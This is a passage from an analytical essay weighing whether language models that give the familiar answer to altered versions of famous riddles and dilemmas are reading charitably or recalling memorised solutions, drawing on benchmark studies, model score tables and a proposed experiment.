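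The defense therefore holds for misspellings and near-misses, and for omitted constraints if the model mentions the repair. It is weak for numbers and fails for inserted adjectives and explicit denials. If models were reading charitably, their familiar answers should become rarer further down the table. Mistral AI's chatbot gave the familiar answer to a case near the bottom when it said that the emphatically male surgeon was the boy's mother. Charity doesn't explain that reply, though a single conversation can't show how often such replies occur.

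A hurried reader would also produce familiar answers. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) tested models that had to do a second task while answering questions about sentences. With the second task, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini were more likely to interpret an implausible sentence as a plausible one. They appeared to rely on content words and general knowledge, and to neglect small grammatical words. That could explain why a model misses a "to" or a "by". It explains missing "dead" less well, because "dead" is a content word. General knowledge about trolley problems might still have overridden it, though.

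### Replies on behalf of the defense

People who retell a story from memory add details, so an inserted detail could be an honest mistake. Kravtchenko and Demberg cite a 1979 study by Bower and colleagues, in which people recalling stories about routine events had trouble distinguishing what the story had mentioned from what it had only implied. But the details people add this way are typical ones. Someone retelling a shopping trip might add that John paid, and someone retelling the trolley problem might add ropes or a shouting bystander. Someone could conceivably add "dead" too, because the five will be dead if nobody acts. But that would have to happen about once in 200 retellings, and it wouldn't explain "living".

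A better reply is that a dilemma about corpses is pointless, which is itself a sign of error. Grice reasoned similarly about irony, where a listener looks for another meaning because the remark would otherwise be entirely pointless. People also correct errors freely when they know that something is wrong. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy-Channel Inference* describes an experiment in which participants knew beforehand that they would be correcting implausible sentences. According to the paper, people make repairs almost every time in tasks like that.

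Ordinary prompts come with no such warning, though, and readers have other ways to deal with an odd remark. Kravtchenko and Demberg describe a 2015 study by Degen, Tessler and Goodman in which people read that "some of the marbles sank" after someone threw them into a pool. "Some" suggests that not all of them sank, although marbles normally do. Readers often kept the suggestion and concluded that the usual physics didn't apply in this case. A reader of the altered trolley problem could likewise accept the corpses and wonder whether the question was a joke or a classroom exercise in careful reading. And anyone who decides that the corpses must be a mistake because they make the question pointless has noticed them and can mention them. At most, then, this reply justifies answering a corrected version of the question while pointing out the correction.

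If the question is a trap, the person who set it chose the word "dead" deliberately, so a reader who correctly infers that person's intent will give the literal answer. Some defenders raise the possibility of a trap to argue that a trusting reader can't be blamed for falling into it. That may excuse the reader, but it undermines the claim that the reader inferred what the speaker meant. Sperber's most sophisticated listener can work out the message without trusting the speaker, by assuming only that the speaker wants to seem well-meaning and competent.

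Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, argues that people who ask chatbots how many rocks a person should eat each day, or how many times "r" appears in "strawberry", already know the answer and want a ridiculous reply to share and talk about. A sensible reply would spoil the fun, so Sarkar concludes that the ridiculous one is correct in this setting. If the same applies to altered riddles, a chatbot that says the male surgeon is the boy's mother has given the asker the reply they wanted.

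This doesn't help the cooperative-reading defense much. The reply is funny because the chatbot seems not to have read the question, and the asker never wanted an answer to the familiar riddle. To be charitable in Sarkar's sense, a model would have to recognise the joke and answer foolishly on purpose, and defenders don't claim that models are doing this.

Sarkar also rejects a closely related argument, the "alternative context defence", which defends a wrong answer by supplying a context in which it would be right. For example, 9.11 is higher than 9.9 if both are software version numbers. Sarkar finds this argument brittle, because spelling out the context in the prompt may not fix the answer, while a slight rewording that adds no context often does. Goodside's riddle illustrates the first problem, since it states the surgeon's sex about as explicitly as English allows and some models still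 gave the familiar answer.

Sarkar's paper is a theoretical essay based on examples from late 2024, and its estimate that "probably zero" of these askers needed the information is a guess. The paper also sets aside subtler errors that might mislead someone, and errors on many altered dilemmas are of that kind. A doctor who asks about parents who have already consented to their child's blood transfusion isn't looking for an answer to laugh at. Some testers, too, want to find out whether a new model has improved and aren't hoping it will fail.

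### When the speaker's intent is in doubt

In another of Grice's examples, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and the other person replies that he's doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. Grice remarks that the listener might well ask what the speaker was implying, unless the context makes it clear. Asking about a detail that doesn't fit is ordinary and cooperative. A chatbot can also ask, or it can state its assumption and carry on.

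Stating the assumption adds a sentence that takes the user a few seconds to read. Let *c* be that inconvenience, *q* the chance that the user meant the altered text literally, and *L* the harm of receiving an answer to the familiar version without knowing it. Stating the assumption is better than silently answering the familiar version whenever *q* × *L* is greater than *c*. With the earlier figures for the missing boat rule, *q* is about one in eleven, so stating the assumption is better if an unmarked wrong answer is more than 11 times as bad as reading one more sentence. That is likely for a real farmer with a large boat.

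In the transfusion case, a model that misreads the question and doesn't flag its assumption will advise overriding parents who have already agreed to the treatment. Flagging would be worthwhile even if *q*, the chance that the user meant the case as written, were far smaller than one in eleven. When the five people in the trolley problem are already dead, the literal reading is probably more likely, so the literal answer should come first and any remark about the usual problem after it. With the misspelling "surgoen", *q* is practically zero, so the answer doesn't need to mention the spelling.

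## The case that models recall the famous version without inferring intent

On the recall account, a model recommends pulling the lever to save five dead people because the prompt closely resembles a very common passage and the model produces what usually follows it. The model does this without weighing how likely the writer was to have made a mistake. The word "dead" has some influence, but the dozens of words that match the familiar version outweigh it.

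In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) attribute such errors to recall of the familiar version. They wrote 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles and tested eleven models on them. The models solved nearly all the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions. They often confidently reproduced a memorised solution, or a justification for it, that no longer fitted the puzzle.

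### How a near-copy can trigger a stored answer

During training, a language model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give the actual next word a higher probability. When a user asks a question, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The prompt does not have to match a training text exactly. If trolley problems in the training data are usually followed by a recommendation to pull the lever, that recommendation will also be probable after a similar text.

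Slightly different copies of a text can also reinforce one another. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this by putting ten copies of a passage into a model's training data and measuring how well the model memorised it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Exact copies scored 0.90. Replacing four tokens (words or pieces of words) in the copies only lowered the score to 0.87, and replacing about a third of the tokens still left it at 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. Thousands of people retelling the trolley problem in their own words could therefore leave a model with a strong memory of the usual version.

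Recall doesn't seem to depend on one particular word either. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a mid-sized model could continue a memorised passage even when words in its opening were replaced with synonyms or other names of the same kind. This didn't always work, but it worked more often than replacing words at random. The researchers concluded that the trigger is a pattern spread across the model's internal states. The phrase "five dead people" may well produce nearly the same pattern as "five people".

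The prompt still competes with memory, for example when it states that the capital of Poland is London. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) identified some attention heads, components that move information between parts of a text, that favor the memorised answer and others that favor the answer in the prompt. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reproduced this competition and shifted its outcome by adjusting the strength of particular heads. But some heads that had appeared to promote true facts also suppressed the true answer when the prompt contained it. These heads may simply suppress whatever the prompt supplies, so the mechanism may be more complicated than a competition between memory and the prompt.

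A single changed word can also disrupt recall. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) tested this by replacing one token at a time in the openings of memorised paragraphs. Memorised paragraphs were harder to disrupt than others on average, but in some of them, replacing a single distinctive token could change most of the next 50 tokens. The recall account therefore can't predict whether the other words will outweigh "dead". Evidence about reciting paragraphs also may not apply to giving a stored verdict in new words, as chatbots usually do with dilemmas.

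Models also don't favor an original solution just because it exists. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed clues from published logic puzzles, so that the original solution became one of several correct ones. Three open models chose the original about as often as the researchers had forecast by assuming no special preference for it. The differences were under one percentage point, with a margin of error of about five or six points either way. Nobody knows whether these models had seen the puzzles in training, so the result doesn't count against the recall account of famous dilemmas.

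### Embers of autoregression

The best-known argument for this kind of explanation predates most of these experiments on altered puzzles. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) started from the task that language models learn first, predicting the next word (autoregression). They predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability shouldn't matter.

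One such task is decoding a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Each coded message has only one correct decoding. GPT-4 got 51% right when the answer was a probable sentence but only 13% when it was an improbable one. In a variation that resembles an altered dilemma, the researchers changed one word of an ordinary sentence before encoding it. One answer should have included "their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 restored the ordinary sentence more often than they gave the correct one.

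McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

This has the same form as the noisy-channel formula, so someone defending the models as charitable might cite it as support. But the error here comes from the model's own uncertainty and doesn't require anyone to have mistyped anything. In noisy-channel inference, the likelihood depends on how often people garble what they mean. In the cipher task, the likelihood should be zero for every output except the correct one, but the model's estimate of it is imprecise, so several outputs remain possible and the model favors the most familiar one.

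The "changed" example could still be a charitable reading, because the coded forms of "chanted" and "changed" differ by one letter and the sender might have made a typo. A typo can't explain another of GPT-4's errors. Given a sentence about a doctor of humanities who founded a university and a newspaper, written in a less common cipher, GPT-4 decoded little of it and produced a famous line instead, "To be or not to be".

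A task in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) provides similar evidence without a cipher. The user asks for a quote ending in "heavy" and supplies the beginning of "Absence makes the heart grow fonder." Because the user has said which ending they want, answering "fonder" can't be a charitable reading of the request. In most model families, larger models were more likely to make this mistake.

Newer models are less prone to answering the familiar version. In a later test for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on this task when they reasoned for longer, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of their tests on o1. It far outperformed earlier models on rare versions of tasks, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47%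 for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Training a model to reason evidently reduces the influence of familiar text without necessarily eliminating it. This is enough for the recall account, since McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable answers are harder for models, not impossible.

### The Einstellung effect

People who favor the recall account often compare the models' behavior to the Einstellung effect. In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water with three jars. With jars that held 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 by filling the largest, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After five practice problems with this solution, participants had to get 18 units from jars holding 15, 39 and 3. Most used the long method again, although 15 and 3 make 18. Almost everyone who had not done the practice problems added the two smaller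 jars.

An altered dilemma is more like a later problem in the series, for which the practised method gave the wrong answer. In one experiment 58% of participants failed it, and in another, with schoolchildren under time pressure, 97% did. The participants read the numbers and used them but had settled on a method too early, and nobody would explain their failures as charitable corrections of a jar they suspected Luchins of mislabelling. A model might likewise process the word "dead" and still give the usual verdict. Luchins also found that the warning "Don't be blind" led over half of the participants to use the simplest method on the remaining problems.

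*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same effect in medical diagnosis. It paired typical patient descriptions with near-copies in which the decisive symptoms pointed to another disease. When GPT-5 had diagnosed the typical patient correctly, it gave the altered patient the same diagnosis 52% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 61% of the time. None of these patients is famous, so the models weren't reciting a well-known text. Charity doesn't explain the errors any better, because a doctor has no reason to assume that patients misreported the decisive symptoms. But the cases were hard, and GPT-5 diagnosed only 54% of the typical patients correctly, so some of these errors may reflect a lack of medical knowledge rather than a fixed habit.

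Luchins's participants formed their habit in about an hour, while a model forms its habits over all of its training. *MemTrapBench* (2026) comes closer to Luchins's design by establishing a method early in a long conversation and then changing the problem. In one example, a model had been making 24 with basic arithmetic and then got a problem that required a factorial. It kept using basic arithmetic and answered 8 × (2 + 2) − 0, which is 32.

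### A bet about what such texts require

One explanation between recall and charity is that a model may have learned that texts of a certain kind nearly always call for a certain kind of answer. Such a model would treat the surgeon question as a riddle and give an answer with a twist, because riddles usually have one. It could do this with a riddle it had never seen, and without inferring what the writer meant.

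Models do seem to infer hidden features of texts, but these features need not include the writer's intent. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Should Embeddings Embed?* that a model's internal representations correspond to whatever summary of the text so far is sufficient for predicting the rest. They found that models encode the mixture of topics in a document. A topic mixture helps explain which words appear, but it doesn't represent what the writer intended or whether they made a slip.

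In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) argue that pattern matching is neither shallow nor a fallback, in models or in people. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios. In one, soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder because it isn't on the stove, but people and models tended to answer "warmer". When the researchers changed the soup to coffee, 79% of people answered correctly, but when they changed it to stew, fewer than 1% did. People usually repeated their mistakes when they saw a question again, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

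The researchers then switched off selected attention heads in the models. Switching off heads that respond to particular content, such as whether the object is a painting or a mountain, made the models' answers much less like people's. Switching off heads that respond to abstract relations had less effect. Studdiford and Lupyan think this sensitivity to content usually helps, because everyday problems are open-ended and their details matter. "Table" reverses the answer in the soup question much as "dead" does in the trolley problem. People overlook it too, so those who make this kind of error aren't necessarily reading charitably either. However, the best models avoided many of these mistakes. GPT-5.2 scored 87%, compared with 71% for people.

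*The Riddle Riddle*, a paper from a Princeton team, also considers this idea but objects that the models still haven't checked whether the riddle needs a trick. In one of its riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the riddle no longer needs a trick.

The objection has force, because details can make an initially sensible assumption unreasonable, and the prompt plainly includes "Monday". Even someone who knew that 95% of riddles contain a trick should give up on the trick once the ordinary answer works. But the team goes too far in concluding that models don't evaluate the content at all. The same models gave trick answers less often on the altered riddles than on the genuine ones, so the changed words had some effect, though not enough to eliminate the trick answers.

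### Does a cooperative inference need a speaker?

If a model's bet of this kind happens to match what the user meant, one could still call the result cooperative. The best argument for this is that theories of inference rarely describe the underlying mechanism. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the cipher study, says in a footnote that it doesn't claim models compute a prior and a likelihood, only that they should behave as if they did. Levy's model of human reading has probabilities for sentences and for edits, but no detailed picture of the speaker. People correct "surgoen" without stopping to think about who typed it, and it would be odd to require more of a machine. A model that learns to predict what people write may also learn a good deal about what they are trying to do, whether or not any part of it represents a person.

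The opposing argument is that cooperation involves a particular speaker. Grice's listener asks why this speaker would say this in this situation, and the answer can change with the speaker. A spelling checker that always changes "teh" to "the" is useful, but it doesn't interpret what the writer meant, so it will ruin a sentence about the typo "teh". Similarly, a model isn't interpreting the speaker if it gives the familiar answer both to a forgetful student and to a logician who has checked every word. The answer may serve the student well, but only because the student happens to resemble the average writer.

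The second argument seems stronger for altered dilemmas, though it doesn't require an explicit mental picture of the speaker. The test is whether evidence about the speaker changes the model's answer. A model could pass it through statistics alone, if it had learned that careful writers mean what they write. Mentioning a speaker isn't enough. In the experiments for *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, one model took "doormat" for the user's typo and a larger model apologised for writing "Rowboat", but the researchers had planted both errors.

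### What each view predicts

Models would probably fail more often on famous dilemmas under any of the three views, so finding that they do doesn't show which view is right. A famous text leaves a stronger memory, but fame also raises the prior probability that someone typing something similar means the original, which makes repair more reasonable. Fame can also make repair less reasonable, because people rarely get the best-known details wrong. A useful test therefore has to vary how plausible the slip is while keeping the fame of the original constant.

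Paraphrasing the original puzzle can also help distinguish recall from charitable reading. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes the usual test for memorisation. A model that relies on memory should keep its answer after a small edit that changes the meaning, but may fail after a paraphrase that preserves it. A charitable reader would also keep the familiar answer if the edit looked like a slip, but should still answer the paraphrase correctly. Moving the altered puzzle to an unfamiliar setting, as in the study by Malek and colleagues, doesn't help separate the views, because all three predict more literal answers.

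Even if a model correctly reports that the five people are dead when asked to repeat the altered detail, it may not have used that fact in its first answer. According to *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), models often fail to challenge a false statement while answering a question, even if they can identify it as false when asked to check.

| Test | Cooperative reading | Recall | Statistical bet |
|---|---|---|---|
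| The original is more famous | More familiar answers, unless fame makes the slip implausible | More familiar answers | More familiar answers, but obscure riddles can also get trick answers |
| The change is a less plausible slip | Far fewer familiar answers | Little difference if the wording is equally close | Little difference, unless the change makes the text look like a different kind of problem |
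| The same altered logic appears in an unfamiliar setting | Mostly literal answers | Mostly literal answers | Literal answers, unless the text still looks like a riddle |
| The user says that the text is correct as written | Literal answers almost every time | Some familiar answers persist | Fewer familiar answers, because such warnings usually precede unusual questions |
| What the reasoning trace says | It may call the change a likely mistake, though silent repair is possible | It omits the change or restates the original detail | It identifies a type of puzzle and doesn't discuss the writer |
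| The user asks the model to restate the altered detail | Correct | Usually correct, since the words are still in the prompt | Usually correct |

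## Whether failures track the fame of the original

Failure on an altered version of a famous puzzle fits both views. Better evidence would be whether models fail more often on the riddles they remember best, and whether their wrong answers look like corrections. Three studies have evidence on this, but only *The Riddle Riddle* measured how well each model knew each original.

### Better memory, worse answers

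*The Riddle Riddle*, a Princeton study, took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, three girls share an umbrella on the way to school and stay dry because it isn't raining. In the altered version it is raining, but the girls have three umbrellas. Nine models answered each of the 60 riddles ten times, without extended reasoning. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the answers and accepted some unexpected ones if they made logical sense.

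On average, the models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. By contrast, 100 people who were given six riddles each got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions right. When models got an altered riddle wrong, they had looked for a trick 90.8% of the time.

To test whether memory was responsible, the team gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. In a pilot, 20% was often too little to identify the riddle. After 60%, most of what remained was a stock question such as "How is that possible?", which a model could guess. The team scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by how much of the original wording it reproduced in order, and counted 0.8 or more as nearly word for word. All nine models could recite the riddle about an echo that begins "I speak without a mouth", but there were others that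 no model could recite.

| Model | Originals recited nearly word for word | Originals solved | Altered riddles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
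| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

The team then checked whether a model's recall of a particular riddle predicted its success, allowing for differences between models and between riddles. The odds of success are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. When recall was one standard deviation higher (roughly a typical difference between scores), the odds of solving the original were 43% higher (an odds ratio of 1.43), and the odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower (an odds ratio of 0.76).

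For example, an 85% chance of solving an original would rise to about 89%, while a 50% chance of solving an altered version would fall to about 43%. Failures on altered riddles therefore increase with memory of the original, but not steeply.

The recall account predicts this pattern, but so does the cooperative-reading defense, because a reader can't restore the original wording of a riddle they don't know. Someone who has never heard the umbrella riddle has no reason to think that "three umbrellas" should be "one umbrella".

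The difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is harder to explain as charitable reading. Each could recite 13 of the 30 originals, yet Gemini solved 86.0% of the altered riddles and Claude only 34.6%. Both were given the same text and had no information about the writer, so if both were estimating the chance that the writer had made a mistake, they should have reached similar conclusions.

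Many of the changes are slips that hardly anyone would make, which weakens the defense that Claude is simply more forgiving. To write the altered umbrella riddle by accident, someone would have to turn one umbrella into three and add the rain. Another original describes a map that has "cities, but no houses; forests, but no trees; and water, but no fish". The altered version lists all six things as present, so the writer would have had to leave out "but no" three times.

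The comparison is also hard to explain with the simplest form of the recall account, because models with equally good memory had very different scores. Something besides memory must determine whether a model gives the stored answer, perhaps how well it checks that answer against the text.

People generally took the altered riddles literally, but this is weaker evidence against the defense than it seems, because most participants probably didn't know the originals. Participants solved only about half of the originals, and the team excluded eight answers because the participant already knew the riddle. Neither people nor models can correct a riddle they don't know. The participants were also answering researchers' questions in a quiet room on campus, where they had little reason to suspect a typing error. A fairer comparison would use people who know the originals by heart.

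The 90.8% figure is also limited because it counts any answer that relies on a trick, whether or not the trick comes from the original riddle. The cooperative-reading defense can explain why a model would answer the original riddle, but not why it would invent a new trick for a riddle that doesn't need one.

### Old solutions with new numbers

Malek and colleagues told the people who simplified their 97 puzzles to choose ones that all language models should know, so the study can't compare famous puzzles with obscure ones. It does include some of the models' full solutions, which show how the models handled the altered details.

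In the chameleon puzzle, for example, when two chameleons of different colours meet, each of those colours loses one and the third gains two. The difference between any two colours therefore either stays the same or changes by three. The chameleons can all end up one colour only if the other two colours both reach zero, which requires the difference between those two to start as a multiple of three. The original numbers, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon, differ by 2, 2 and 4, so the chameleons cannot all become one colour. The altered puzzle has 15 purple chameleons, so 15 meetings between purple and yellow ones turn all 47 maroon.

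Gemini 1.5 Pro answered no to the altered puzzle. It started with the correct numbers, 15, 15 and 17, and used the kind of argument about remainders that solves the original. Done correctly, that argument doesn't rule out 47 maroon chameleons, because 47 and 17 both leave a remainder of 2 when divided by three. Gemini gave 47 a remainder of 1 and concluded that the chameleons couldn't all turn maroon.

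OpenAI's o1 also used 15 and an argument about remainders, but it got the arithmetic right and answered yes. It never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair off. Its argument ruled out every colour except maroon, but didn't show that the chameleons could all turn maroon.

Neither model treated the number 15 as a slip, since a reader who thought the writer meant 13 would have done the calculation with 13. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a similar mistake with a river crossing in which the boat's limit had been changed from 100 kg to 300 kg. It calculated that the people and supplies weighed 290 kg and noted that this was within the limit. Then it said they couldn't all cross together because the boat could carry only 300 kg, and planned five crossings.

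Sometimes a model kept the altered word and made up a reason for the familiar answer. One altered puzzle has two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, which makes five ducks. The original has only ducks, and the answer is three. o1 answered three and explained that "Chicken" was the nickname of one of the ducks. It wasn't reading "chicken" as a mistake for "duck", because that reading wouldn't have needed the nickname.

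The researchers picked some of these examples because they were amusing, so their counts for the whole set are a better guide. GPT-4o gave 78 wrong answers. In 31 of them, it nearly copied the original solution, which charitable reading could explain. In another 32, it brought in assumptions or steps from the original without reproducing its solution. A reader who had silently corrected the puzzle should have produced a clean solution to the original. Charity could therefore explain at most about 40% of GPT-4o's wrong answers. For o1, which nearly copied the original solution in 22 of its 39 wrong answers, the limit is about 56%.

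The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved. The last two columns cover the 64 puzzles that the researchers also retold in a new setting, as in the version with football fans. A dash means the researchers gave no score for that model.

| Model | 97 originals | 97 altered | 64 altered | The same 64, retold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79 | 18 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78 | 38 | 53 | 70 |
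| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | – | – | 36 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 63 | 55 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68 | 34 | 41 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64 | 28 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77 | 48 | 55 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 20 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 87 | 60 | 50 | 59 |
| o3 | 88 | 74 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 88 | 60 | 67 | 73 |

The higher scores in the last column fit both views, and the way the researchers built the set probably exaggerated the gaps. Their instructions were to check that large models still got an altered puzzle wrong, and to try another edit if the models got it right. But they had a model write each retold version and kept it only if the same model could solve it. The five-percentage-point gap for o3 is about three puzzles.

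### Telling models not to assume

Not all of the 25 puzzles that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues altered were famous. Some came from Wikipedia and puzzle forums, and others were new riddles that ChatGPT wrote and the team edited. On the 149 altered versions, o3 scored 60%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%, Claude Sonnet 4 54%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-4o 30%. Five open models, several of them small, scored between 22% and 50%. The paper includes no human scores, so it adds little to the human comparison in *The Riddle Riddle*.

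In the familiar version of one puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room of fires, a room of armed guards and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years, and so are dead. The altered version changes three years to three days. GPT, Gemini and Claude all still chose the lions' room, saying that after three days the lions would be dead, or at least too weak to be dangerous. In fact, lions are still alive and dangerous after three days without food. A reader who thought the writer meant three years could have said so, or talked about three years without comment, but the models applied the old conclusion to the new number.

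Another puzzle gives more support to the view that models are reading charitably. Three ants sit at the corners of a triangle and start walking along its edges. In the original, each ant picks a direction at random, which gives eight equally likely combinations. The ants avoid a collision only if they all go clockwise or all go anticlockwise, so the probability of a collision is 6/8, or 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide.

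GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4, but one response began with the stated assumption that the phrase meant each ant picks a direction at random. This flagged repair was reasonable, because picking at random makes little sense when there is only one option, but the benchmark marked it wrong. It is the clearest case in the three studies of a model correcting the writer's wording, and the altered phrase does look like a mistake.

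In another prompt, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told models to read the problem twice, not to use memorised solutions and not to assume "standard" interpretations unless the problem stated them. This comes close to telling them that the text is correct as written. If the models had been giving familiar answers out of charity, these instructions should have stopped most of those answers.

Scores rose only modestly. The best open model, from the Qwen family, improved from 50% to 56%, and the weakest, from Mistral, from 22% to 28%. The commercial models improved by about ten percentage points. Some of the remaining errors were surely reasoning failures, since even the altered puzzles can be hard for small models, which may also follow a long list of rules badly. Still, these modest gains are probably the strongest evidence in the three studies against the defense. They are much easier to explain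 if the models were recalling an answer or a method that the instructions didn't override.

### An experiment that would separate fame from slips

None of these studies varied the fame of a puzzle separately from the chance that someone would make the change by accident. Researchers could start such an experiment by asking several hundred people to retell puzzles from memory and counting how often they dropped or changed each detail. That would show, for example, how often people forget the limit on the farmer's boat, and whether anyone says that the five people on the trolley track are dead.

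The researchers would then write two altered versions of each puzzle, one with a mistake people often make and one with a mistake they almost never make. Both versions should differ from the original by the same number of words, and both should change the answer. To measure fame, they could use the Princeton team's test and ask each model to recite the original. A model would still have to recognise the less famous puzzles, because otherwise it couldn't correct them.

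The noisy-channel formula roughly predicts what a charitable reader would do. Suppose that 99% of people who type a near-copy of a famous puzzle mean the original, and that 90% do for a less famous one. Suppose also that a likely slip happens once in 20 retellings, an unlikely one happens once in 2,000, and, as before, half of those who want an altered puzzle write exactly the text in question. The experiment would replace the assumed slip rates with measured ones.

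| Puzzle and change | Odds that the writer made a slip | Charitable reader | Recall account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, likely slip | About 10 to 1 in favor | Familiar answer | Familiar answer |
| Famous, unlikely slip | About 10 to 1 against | Literal answer | Familiar answer |
| Less famous, likely slip | About even | Either answer, or both | Fewer familiar answers |
| Less famous, unlikely slip | More than 100 to 1 against | Literal answer | Fewer familiar answers |

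The two views differ most on famous puzzles whose alteration is unlikely to be a slip. If models gave the familiar answer about as often on these as when a slip was likely, that would be strong evidence against the charitable-reading defense. If the familiar answers mostly disappeared, the recall account would have to explain why models' answers depend on how likely the slip is.

Thirty puzzles would probably be too few. Reliably detecting a fall in familiar answers from 60% to 40% takes roughly 95 puzzles of each kind, though fewer would be enough if both changes were made to the same puzzles. Running each puzzle ten times makes the score for that puzzle more precise but provides little evidence about other puzzles.

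An easier first step would be to use the data that the Princeton team has already released. People could rate how easily someone might make each of the 30 changes by accident, and researchers could compare the ratings with the models' answers. Some changes are plausible slips. In one riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six and one egg is still in the basket, because the last person took the basket too. In the altered version only five people take an egg, a number someone could easily get wrong. But hardly anyone would give the girls three umbrellas by accident.

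### Newer models make fewer of these errors

Scores on altered puzzles have improved a great deal since 2024, though unevenly. In the study by Malek and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 18% of the 97 altered puzzles, Gemini 2.0 Flash 38% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 63%. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o solved 20%, o1 60% and o3 74%. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 47.0% of the altered riddles and Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.0%.

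But GPT-5.4 did slightly worse in that study than the older GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A newer or larger model isn't always better at this, at least when it answers without extended reasoning.

Newer models have done very well with reasoning. The *GPT vs Opus frontier model reasoning benchmark report* (2026) describes a homemade test from May 2026 with 94 short prompts, including altered riddles. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 each got 92 or 93 right, mostly at high reasoning-effort settings. GPT-5.4 got 93 right at its highest setting, although without reasoning it had solved only 43.3% of the Princeton team's altered riddles. The two tests used different questions, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large.

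The models missed four prompts between them, none of which was an altered version of a famous riddle. One was a question about whether to call a pet rock that had run away or wait for it to come home. GPT-5.5 said to wait, which the test marked wrong because rocks can't run away. A cooperative listener might well have given the same answer to play along with the joke.

The evidence for the newest models is only indirect. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes an exam that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. Models answer easy questions, including simple logic puzzles, repeatedly and get credit only if they are right every time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with just over 92%. When one correct answer per question was enough, the top twelve models all scored at least 99.3%, so their errors on these questions were mostly occasional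 lapses.

The exam doesn't specifically test altered versions of famous puzzles, but its method would be useful for testing them. A charitable reader has the same evidence about the writer each time it sees the same prompt, so it should usually reach the same conclusion, unless the writer is about as likely to have made a slip as not. A model that gives the familiar answer in two runs out of ten and the literal answer in the other eight probably isn't judging the chance of a slip consistently.

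Newer, better models give the familiar answer less often, which is a problem for the cooperative-reading defense. People presumably forget the farmer's boat limit about as often as they did in 2024, so if the familiar answer was helpful then, it should still be helpful now. The newer models should also be better at working out what people mean. Either the older models were wrong about what people meant, or the newer ones have become less charitable.

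A defender could reply that the people asking have changed. Altered riddles have become popular online, and cpldcpu's collection has been on GitHub since at least November 2024. Someone who types a near-copy of a famous puzzle today may therefore be more likely to have changed it on purpose, and if so, a charitable reader should answer literally more often. But in the missing boat rule example, the share of people who want an altered puzzle would have to rise from 1% to 9% to make the odds even, and nobody knows whether it has risen that much. A change in who is asking also can't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differed so widely in the same study.

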